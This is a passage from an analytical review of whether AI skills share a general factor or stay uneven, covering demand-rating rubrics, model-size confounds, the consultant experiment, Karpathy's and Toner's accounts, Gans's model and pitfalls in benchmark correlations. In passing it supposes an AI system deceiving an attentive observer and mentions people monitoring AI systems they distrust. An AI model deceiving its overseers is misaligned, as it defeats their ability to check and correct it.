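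### Rating what each task demands

The results of factor analysis depend on which models are in the sample, and more data may not solve this problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that analyses of language models only months apart found different factors. They suggest starting from the tasks instead, by rating how much of each ability a question demands.

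They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

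Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure knowledge of natural science, for instance, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the demand for that knowledge. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on this scale. This score depends on that model's own answers, so adding other models to the study would not change it.

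The profiles show why an average can mislead. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, yet they predict failure because the task requires level 4 in the second ability, where the model has only level 2, and its other abilities can't make up the difference.

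The profiles also support a distinction between knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length before answering had clear advantages in logic and mathematics, even when fairly small. Like the earlier result on instruction tuning, this suggests that different ways of developing a model improve different abilities.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate from a question's ratings how likely the model was to answer correctly. They scored the programs by how often a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79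 on new ones.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed. The 88% is probably the same ranking measure, on which the prediction programs for the two models scored 0.88 and 0.87, rather than the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would already be right 71% of the time.

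The ratings overlap, and some pairs correlate above 0.8, so these results do not show that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. This fits better with a few abilities than with one or a great many.

### Model size as a common cause

Model size raises a further problem for factor analysis, because larger models tend to do better on every kind of test. A general factor might then be little more than a measure of size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that size should enter the analysis as a cause of the abilities:

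ability k of model m = wₖ · log(size of m) + a remainder

The abilities then determine the test scores through loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. In the new version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

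The general factor broke up because Kearns had transformed the scores to undo the S-shaped relationship between ability and test performance, not because the analysis removed the effect of model size. A version with the transformed scores but without model size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Several measures of overall fit were slightly better without size, while measures that penalise complexity were better with it.

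A more direct check is to remove the part of each score that model size predicts and correlate what remains. This lowered the mean correlation between the subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains. If every correlation were 0.48, the first component would still account for about half the variance of 19 tests. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect differences in training data and total compute, which the number of parameters does not capture.

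Kearns also compared how well the new factors and principal components predicted scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. The new factors had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

Whether to control for model size depends on the question. Controlling for it helps someone choosing between two models of the same size, who wants to know how their abilities differ apart from size. But it would be a mistake for forecasting when several skills will arrive, because growth in size is one reason skills improve together.

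### When a small factor matters

A factor that explains little of the overall variance can still explain most of the variation in one skill. Suppose that a factor's overall share is s, that there are K benchmarks, and that only n of them load on the factor, all equally. Then

share of the variance in each of those n benchmarks = s × K / n

Take 32 benchmarks, five of which measure how well a model operates a computer. The other 27 load 0.9 on a general factor. The five computer-use benchmarks load 0.5 on the general factor and 0.8 on a separate factor of their own. Squaring the loadings gives these shares:

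| | 27 other benchmarks | 5 computer-use benchmarks | All 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 81% | 25% | 72% |
| Computer-use factor | 0% | 64% | 10% |
| Peculiar to each benchmark | 19% | 11% | 18% |

All the benchmarks in this example correlate positively, with a mean correlation of 0.71, and the general factor accounts for 72% of the total variance. The computer-use factor accounts for 64% of the variation in computer-use scores, more than twice as much as the general factor, though someone looking only at the totals could reasonably dismiss it.

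If two models have the same general capability but differ by one standard deviation on the computer-use factor, the weaker model will score 0.8 standard deviations lower on the computer-use benchmarks. To catch up by improving only on the general factor, it would have to gain 1.6 standard deviations on that factor (0.8 / 0.5).

The small factor makes little difference to a prediction of a model's average score, but it matters a great deal when an outcome requires computer use and the best models are not yet good enough at it. Once they are well above the required level, differences on the factor no longer affect whether the outcome is possible.

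A factor's overall share also depends on what the benchmark designers chose to measure. Adding five more computer-use benchmarks of the same kind would raise the factor's share from 10% to 17% without any change in the models. A skill that few benchmarks cover will therefore look unimportant, even if much depends on it.

Epoch AI's data may contain a real case of this kind. The four agentic benchmarks in the table above make up 54% of the Claudiness component, measured by squared weights, but none is among the twelve benchmarks that make up about 80% of the general component. If the estimated scores have not distorted this pattern, general capability is a weaker predictor of how well a model can operate a computer than of how well it answers science questions. Tests of computer use would then be a better guide to that skill than an overall index.

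## The view that AI skills are uneven and will stay so

Supporters of this view focus on differences between tasks rather than between models. They expect models to keep outperforming professionals at some tasks while failing at others that look no harder. They can accept that benchmark scores correlate strongly, but they doubt that anyone can tell from a single level of capability which tasks a model can do now or will master next.

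### The consultant experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues imagine a line between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it worsens it. They call the line jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides. Their working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the research in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

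The journal version covers 758 consultants, who first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the April 2023 version), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The others had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the accompanying notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

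| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of shoe tasks (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Correct choice of brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of brand advice (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Minutes spent on brand advice | 38 | 31 | 26 |

GPT-4 raised the quality of work on the shoe tasks by 30%, or 34% with the prompting advice. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports a gain of up to 40%, which is above these figures but close to the 39% in the journal version's data when shoe design specialists graded the work.

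On the brand task, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 19 percentage points. (The article's abstract calls this "19% less likely", but relative to 84.5% the fall is about 23%.) Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The prompting advice may have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

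Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted the brand task until GPT-4 could not easily solve it from the instructions alone. Because the experiment used a single task, chosen this way, it cannot show how many tasks lie outside the frontier or what they have in common. It gives better evidence that skilled professionals often failed to notice when AI output was misleading on a familiar kind of work. The brand task may be easy for current models.

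### Why models peak where computers can check the answers

The best-known explanation for the unevenness comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI who helped popularise the idea of "jagged intelligence". He argues in *Verifiability* that models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check.

The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Karpathy says this requires a task that the model can restart, attempt many times, and have scored automatically. Programming exercises meet these conditions because a computer can automatically test thousands of attempted solutions. Business strategy does not, because a company cannot replay the last five years to see how another plan would have turned out. For tasks like that, developers have to train models to imitate human examples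 or hope that skills carry over from other tasks.

Karpathy therefore expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, possibly beyond the level of top experts. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine common sense with knowledge of a particular situation. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he adds that comparisons with animals are misleading. Human brains evolved for the survival of a tribe, while developers train language models to imitate text, solve mathematical puzzles and win users' votes. There is no reason to expect such different processes to produce the same strengths.

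This explanation is compatible with a large general factor. If all the leading developers use similar training methods, their models should have similar strengths and weaknesses, and weaknesses that all models share do not show up in the correlations between scores.

But ease of checking cannot fully explain the unevenness. A computer can easily check a count of the objects in a picture, yet counting was a weak point even for GPT-6 Astra, the best model on HumanSightBench. Karpathy has since named a second cause, which is that developers choose what to train on partly by the revenue they expect from it, and few customers will pay for a model that counts objects in pictures.

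In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would make little sense if developers were close to building a system that learns as people do. On this account, a model's capability profile depends partly on which skills developers chose to teach.

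Some famous gaps have closed once developers paid attention to them. ChatGPT long miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". In an interview published by the software company Sana Labs, the interviewer said OpenAI had announced a fix only a couple of weeks earlier, when models were already good enough to win gold at mathematical olympiads. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives a later example of a model that writes excellent code but gives bad advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash, when the car has to get there too. Dubach uses ease of checking mainly to predict what AI will automate next, which is a weaker claim than saying the remaining gaps are permanent.

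### Four sources of unevenness

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, gives a broader account in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Toner agrees that AI skills are uneven partly because some results are hard to check. Planning a child's summer, for instance, is not intellectually demanding, but it involves camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans, and a reward for getting it right is hard to define.

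AI skills are also uneven because some tasks depend on information that is hard to fit into a prompt. A code base is already text, so a programmer can paste all of it into a model's input. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants across several awkward university systems. The colleague has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads and relationships, and a system built for one university might not work at another.

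Toner's third source is the presence of adversaries, which can make a model that is dependable in one setting unsafe in another. Scientists who use AI in their own research want it to succeed, and nobody is trying to trick it. An AI customer-service agent on the open web may meet people who try to manipulate it, and a military system faces an enemy with strong reasons to do so.

Finally, physical work differs from cognitive work, but the boundary between them is less clear than it seems. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking through the venue. An experienced chemist can advise a colleague over a video call, which counts as a cognitive task, but the advice draws on decades of work with laboratory equipment. Toner doubts that a system without such experience would advise as well.

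These sources of unevenness are plausible, but Toner supports them with examples and does not measure how much each contributes. Some are also likely to last longer than others. Better records or longer inputs could solve some problems of missing context, but an adversary will keep looking for new weaknesses as defences improve.

In Toner's view, AI could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks and still be very uneven for a long time before that. Toner compares this to mixing hot and cold fluids, where the final temperature is easy to predict but hot and cold patches can persist for a long time and form complicated patterns. Toner does not conclude that progress will stop or that its effects will be small.

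If AI skills stay uneven, forecasters should pay more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them, and how heavily people can use each one. Some skills may be easy to scale up 100,000-fold while others remain slow and laborious. The order affects who gains power and who can respond to problems, which affects what developers build next.

Toner also argues for working now on the use of AI for biodefence, cyberdefence and safety research, because these protective uses might lag behind the dangerous ones if skills improve unevenly. People could reasonably wait for better models if all skills improved together. A long uneven period could also have an advantage, because people would remain useful partners for AI systems and could help to monitor and restrict those they did not trust.

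### Would the gaps close?

Toner mentions two common replies. One is that unevenness will stop mattering once companies can hire "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker can. The other is that AI will soon be able to do AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner accepts that the people who expect this might be right.

The first reply assumes that the important gaps have already closed, at least for remote work, and does not explain how that would happen. Toner answers that uneven systems may transform much of the economy before a drop-in worker exists. Organisations that learn to work around the gaps would then gain an advantage over those that wait.

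Automated research offers a way to close the gaps. It should help most where models lack good practice tasks, because an automated researcher could create and test large numbers of them. It would help less where feedback takes years or nobody has written down the necessary information. AI research is itself a mixture of tasks, and it is easier to check whether an experiment ran correctly than whether it was worth running.

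The writer Tomas Pueyo raised a simpler objection in a widely shared drawing. Human abilities are roughly fixed while AI abilities are growing fast, so even a model's weakest skills may eventually exceed the human level. Its skills could stay as uneven as ever, but all the required ones would be good enough.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who co-authored the consultant experiment, responded to this objection in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing in December 2025. His main counterexample was memory, which had improved very little while reading, mathematics and reasoning advanced quickly. Language models did not permanently learn from new tasks. Pueyo's argument works only if every important skill keeps improving. Karpathy was similarly cautious in October 2025. Willison (2025) reports that he estimated it would take about a decade to fix the lack of continual learning and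 other weaknesses.

Mollick also argued that a small gap in AI's abilities can block a much larger task. Researchers had used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and did in two days what would normally take about 12 years. It was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

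Such a bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. Developers concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, everything that depended on it can advance at once. In Mollick's example, models could already summarise a book well, but their presentation slides were dull until Google released a much better image generator.

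A lasting gap in AI skills may not provide lasting protection. If models have every skill needed for a harmful outcome except one, gaining that skill could make the outcome possible with little warning. How soon this happens would depend partly on whether the missing skill is commercially valuable. Developers have strong reasons to improve memory, for instance, because many ordinary jobs require it.

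### Gaps between subjects and gaps between similar prompts

People use "jagged" for two patterns. A model may be strong in mathematics and weak at interpreting pictures, which is a gap between subjects. It may also answer one question correctly and fail on a slightly different version. In *On Jagged AGI*, an April 2025 post quoted by lennxa, Mollick noted that test scores can change dramatically with the wording of the questions.

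Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical account of gaps between similar prompts. The model places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answers at certain points on the line and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer varies randomly along the line, so an estimate becomes less reliable further from the known points. For a task at position x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

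error at x = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two adjacent ones. The average error over a gap of length L is L/6.

Users encounter long gaps more often than one might expect. Gans gives the example of a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span they experience along the way is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

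In the full model, known points lie at random with an average density of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, which gives

average error = (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ)

Gans treats larger and better-trained models as having a higher λ. Doubling λ halves the average error, but long gaps remain just as long relative to short ones, so relative jaggedness stays the same however much the AI improves.

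However, whether a skill is usable depends on the size of its errors, not their relative spread. Suppose any error above a fixed limit makes an answer useless. When the average error equals that limit, Gans's formulas imply that about 38% of tasks have errors above it. Doubling λ reduces this share to about 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to about 1%. Random gaps between similar prompts may therefore persist in relative terms, while useless answers may soon become rare enough for many purposes.

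Gaps between subjects can last longer. Gans notes that in practice training data covers some areas more densely than others, so some areas can stay hard even for very large models. Suppose training covers mathematics ten times as densely as another subject, and progress doubles the density in both. The weaker subject will always need about 3.3 more doublings to reach the same average error, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. At one doubling a year, it would reach any error threshold more than three years after mathematics.

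A gap between subjects is therefore more likely than a gap between prompts to delay a required skill by years. But small gaps between prompts can also matter when a task has many steps and no chance to correct mistakes. If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing, a 100-step task will succeed only 37% of the time. If the system can detect each failure and retry once with the same odds, the success rate rises to 99%. Occasional failures are thus a smaller obstacle to writing software, where tests reveal many errors, than to deceiving an attentive observer, who may not give the system a second chance.

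Gans's model is deliberately simple, and these numbers illustrate how it works rather than forecast real progress. The model helps explain the consultant experiment. A user who knows where an AI is reliable can benefit from it even if it is too unreliable for general use. The consultants did not know where GPT-4 was reliable, and those who relied on it for the brand task often got the wrong answer.

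### The gaps in late 2026

In April 2025, Mollick described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI", or jagged artificial general intelligence (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that the models were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where to use them.

In June, Mollick (2026) reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Claude Fable was better than earlier models at every task tried. In September, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work when people guided them properly. We would also expect such broad improvement if there were a general factor.

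The most recent assessment, Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there and says its remaining gaps are no longer due to simple errors or invented facts.

One test was to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published writing, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next resembled a children's game in which the user had to ring bells. The model also explained the effects of poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not identified any of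 them itself. Mollick was unsure whether this reflected a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or vague instructions.

In another test, Fable 5.2 had to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take only 20 minutes of Mollick's time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments and prepared a marketing plan. The work would have impressed Mollick if a team of business students had done it. He stopped the experiment before the business launched, so the conclusion that AI probably cannot yet run a business consistently on its own is a judgement rather than a test result.

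Taste and judgement are hard to check automatically, so these gaps fit Karpathy's explanation fairly well. However, they come from one person's experience with a few tasks. Mollick also thought that a video Fable made using only code showed creativity at the level of a human expert. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the examples convincing but could not afford to test the model on them. Downes also quotes Mollick wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last, so Mollick was not predicting that it would be permanent.

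Some older examples of failure no longer describe the best models well. The Cochrane system could not email scientists, whereas Fable 5.2 offered to send public records requests to local governments. Another of the older examples, cited by Toner, is a Claude model that ran a small shop at Anthropic in 2025. It turned down $100 for drinks worth $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss. Fable 5.2's business plan suggests much better commercial judgement, but a plan does not show whether the model would avoid such mistakes over months of trading.

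Simple visual errors have lasted longer. Toner pointed out that leading models from 2024 could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to count how often two lines crossed. Much newer models still failed at similar tasks in the 2026 tests with tangled ropes and steaming mugs. Mollick's claim that the gaps are no longer simple errors therefore fits the research, writing and coding in the November tests better than it fits vision.

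## What correlations between scores can and cannot show

A strong general factor is compatible with a very uneven profile, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. Analysts usually remove that information beforehand by rescaling the tests.

### What rescaling removes

The usual rescaling turns each score x into

z = (x − mean of the test) / standard deviation of the test

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. After this step, every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whether the models solved most of it or almost none of it.

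Suppose that three successive models take a mathematics test and a clock-reading test:

| | Mathematics | Clocks | Mathematics, rescaled | Clocks, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Second model | 75 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Third model | 90 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 50 | 90 | not used | not used |

The two rescaled columns are identical, so the correlation is 1 and a single component accounts for all the variance. Yet the third model is 40 points ahead of people in mathematics and 60 points behind them at reading clocks. Both results would be the same if the models had scored 80, 90 and 100 on the clock test, which would put the third model ahead of people on both tests.

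The first model in the example already beats people at mathematics. If each new model gains another 10 points on the clock test, models will match people on it six releases after the third.

Models can also have almost flat profiles when their skills are statistically unrelated. Suppose four models score 68, 68, 72 and 72 in coding and 68, 72, 68 and 72 in translation. The correlation is exactly zero and two components each explain half the variance, so there is no general factor. But if people score 70 on both tests, every model is within two points of them on both.

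Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new measuring device with an established one. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, warn that correlation is misleading for this purpose. In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, a sensor's blood-oxygen readings at rest differed from the reference by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. The correlation was still low because the reference readings barely varied.

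### Pooling old and new models

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Later models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the sample covers several years. Suppose that release date accounts for the same share s of the variance on both tests. Then

pooled correlation = s + (1 − s) × correlation after removing the effect of date

Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks. If the trend accounted for 60% on every benchmark, any two would correlate at 0.60 even if, among models released at the same time, scores on one were unrelated to scores on another. The first principal component of the five benchmarks would then account for 68% of the total variance, which could easily be mistaken for a strong general factor.

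The real correlations are not just a product of the calendar, however. After Krakauer removed the trend, the five tests still had a mean correlation of 0.71. The formula then gives a pooled correlation of 0.88, which is almost exactly what the first component's 90% share of the original scores implies. (Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an original mean of 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks.)

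Epoch AI gives two examples of how release dates can affect its correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and this wide range pushes the correlations up. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may rank models differently within such a narrow window. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 therefore combines some values that are probably too high with others that are probably too low.

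A narrow window lowers correlations because the real differences between models shrink while the random errors in their scores do not. Suppose that two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with errors of its own. If V is the variance of the ability among the models and E is the variance of the errors, then

correlation = V / (V + E)

Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the tests is 100/125, or 0.80. If the abilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it is 9/34, or 0.26, and someone who saw only these models might conclude that the tests measure different skills. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) gives a medical example. Waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85 among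 150 adults with diabetes, but the correlations within separate weight groups were different.

The best AI models often have very similar scores. Stanford HAI reports that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of professional work such as tax and legal reasoning. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Chance therefore partly determines how such models rank, and their rankings on two different tests are unlikely to match.

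Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from release dates by subtracting a straight-line trend from each benchmark's scores and repeating the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept only one factor. The 14.9-point drop was just under the 15 points Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one entry for each base model, instead of one for each reasoning setting, the share fell 24.1 points from 90.2%.

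Removing the trend also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, so it is not always the right correction. The adjusted correlation measures whether a model that is ahead of its time in coding tends to be ahead in other skills as well. The pooled correlation partly reflects the improvement of all the skills over the years, which would raise the correlation even if they had improved for unrelated reasons.

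### Has the general factor started to break up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. The study covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Only 246 of the 546 possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive.

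The main analysis used five tests: MMLU's multiple-choice exams, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Nineteen models had scores on all five. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for about 7%.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, leaving out the science test:

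| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor peaked while every developer relied on larger models and more data. It weakened as developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

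The 64% figure cannot support this conclusion because it comes from only four models. If four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain about 25% of the variance across thousands of models, but roughly 60% on average across only four, because some tests would agree by chance. The result for the last period is therefore hard to distinguish from noise and doesn't reliably indicate how strong the general factor was.

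The correlations are just as uncertain. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. It gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation among fifteen models when the true value is near zero. By the same formula, 1/√(n − 1), the standard error for four models is 0.58. By comparison, the mean correlation fell by 0.30 between the last two periods.

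Krakauer also points to the second component in the last period, whose variance of 1.88 is above a common cut-off of 1. That value is too high. Four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4, and the first component takes 64% of it, which leaves only 1.44. The corrected value is still above 1, but random data for four models and four tests usually gives a second component above 1 too. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and calls the second dimension "suggestive". In the seven analyses where parallel analysis was possible, it never kept a second component.

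The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better evidence because the two periods it compares have eight and seven models. On five tests the fall was from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that the fall must be real because models within each period came out only months apart, which leaves little time for a trend. But the first of these periods lasted thirteen months and the second only six, so the models in the second may have been more alike.

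The formula for a narrow window shows how large this effect could be. A correlation of 0.90 means V is 9 times E, and a correlation of 0.73 means V is 2.7 times E. If the tests and their errors stayed the same, a 45% reduction in the standard deviation of the models' abilities would produce the whole fall. Models released within six months could quite plausibly be that much more alike than models released over thirteen months.

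Saturation could have added to the fall. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, often near the maximum, that the test no longer separates them. All four tests in the comparison date from 2021 or earlier, and Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU level off at about 94%. The average score on the five-test set rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, which left less room for models' scores to differ.

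Saturation is a common problem with older tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found that saturation was most consistently linked to their age and number of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. Two saturated tests can have a low correlation even if the skills they were meant to measure are as closely linked as ever.

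Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After subtracting the first component from the scores on the five tests, Krakauer correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same mean. The five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders must then add up to about zero, which means that if some are positive, others have to be negative. When K remainders vary equally and always add up to zero, their mean correlation is

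−1 / (K − 1)

For five tests this is −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations may still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53. But when Krakauer removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations were at least 0.47, so models that scored above the trend on one test tended to score above it on the others.

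Removing the trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Krakauer thinks 77% describes the present state of the field because it matches the five-test figure for mid-2024. The match may be a coincidence, since the adjusted figure covers all 19 models, including those from the period when the factor was supposedly strongest.

Zhu's leaderboard data come from July 2026, almost two years after Krakauer's last period began, and the first component still accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu used different benchmarks and pooled models of different ages, so the general factor may still have weakened somewhat. But such a high share would be surprising if the factor had broken up in late 2024.

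### Which tests, and which models took them

A set of similar tests will almost automatically produce a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* acknowledges that the high loadings of all ten benchmarks in its own analysis also suggest that many of them measure the same thing.

When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the five main tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 62%. MMLU-Pro had a correlation of only 0.04 with the programming test. But only nine models had scores on all six tests, compared with nineteen for the original five. The fall could come from the new test or from the loss of ten models, and the data are not enough to tell which.

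Analysts often have to choose between a broad set of tests and a large set of models. Zhu's leaderboard had one benchmark that combined images and text, and Zhu left it out of the main analysis because keeping it would have cut the number of configurations with complete scores from 96 to at most 66. This was reasonable, but understanding pictures is one of the best-known weaknesses of language models, and the twelve remaining benchmarks cannot show whether that ability correlates with the models' other skills.

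The scores are also not missing at random. In Krakauer's data, old models often lack scores on new tests and new models on old ones, so an analysis that requires complete scores over-represents models from the years in between. In Zhu's data, only 103 of 421 configurations had scores on the three least-used tests of professional and agentic work, so Zhu limits the conclusions to the 96 configurations with complete scores.

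The first factor's share also depends on the type of correlation used. When Zhu used rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, the first factor's share of the common variance rose by 20 points, to 94.5%. This rise was larger than the estimated effect of removing release dates in the main analysis. Percentages from studies that used different methods are therefore hard to compare, even when the models and tests are similar.

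Other distortions make correlations too low. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 openly available models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests rank all the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, that means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

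Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including pairs from different subjects, and the first component of the new scores accounted for 86% of the variance. This evidence is broader than the earlier result, which covered only two sets of mathematical word problems. Unequal preparation seems to hide part of what models have in common. However, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the models ranged from very small to 14 billion parameters, a range wide enough to raise correlations by itself. The new scores also measure what models could do after practice, which may differ from what they can do on release.

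### Predicting models better than any seen before

Forecasters mostly want to know about future models, which will probably be better than any in their data. A statistical pattern among existing models may not hold for better ones.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes between two tasks that are easy to confuse: estimating a test score from a few of the test's questions, and filling in scores missing from a table of models and tests. BenchPress, the program by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, fills in missing scores. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied estimation from a few questions, which should be easier because the questions come from the same test as the score being predicted.

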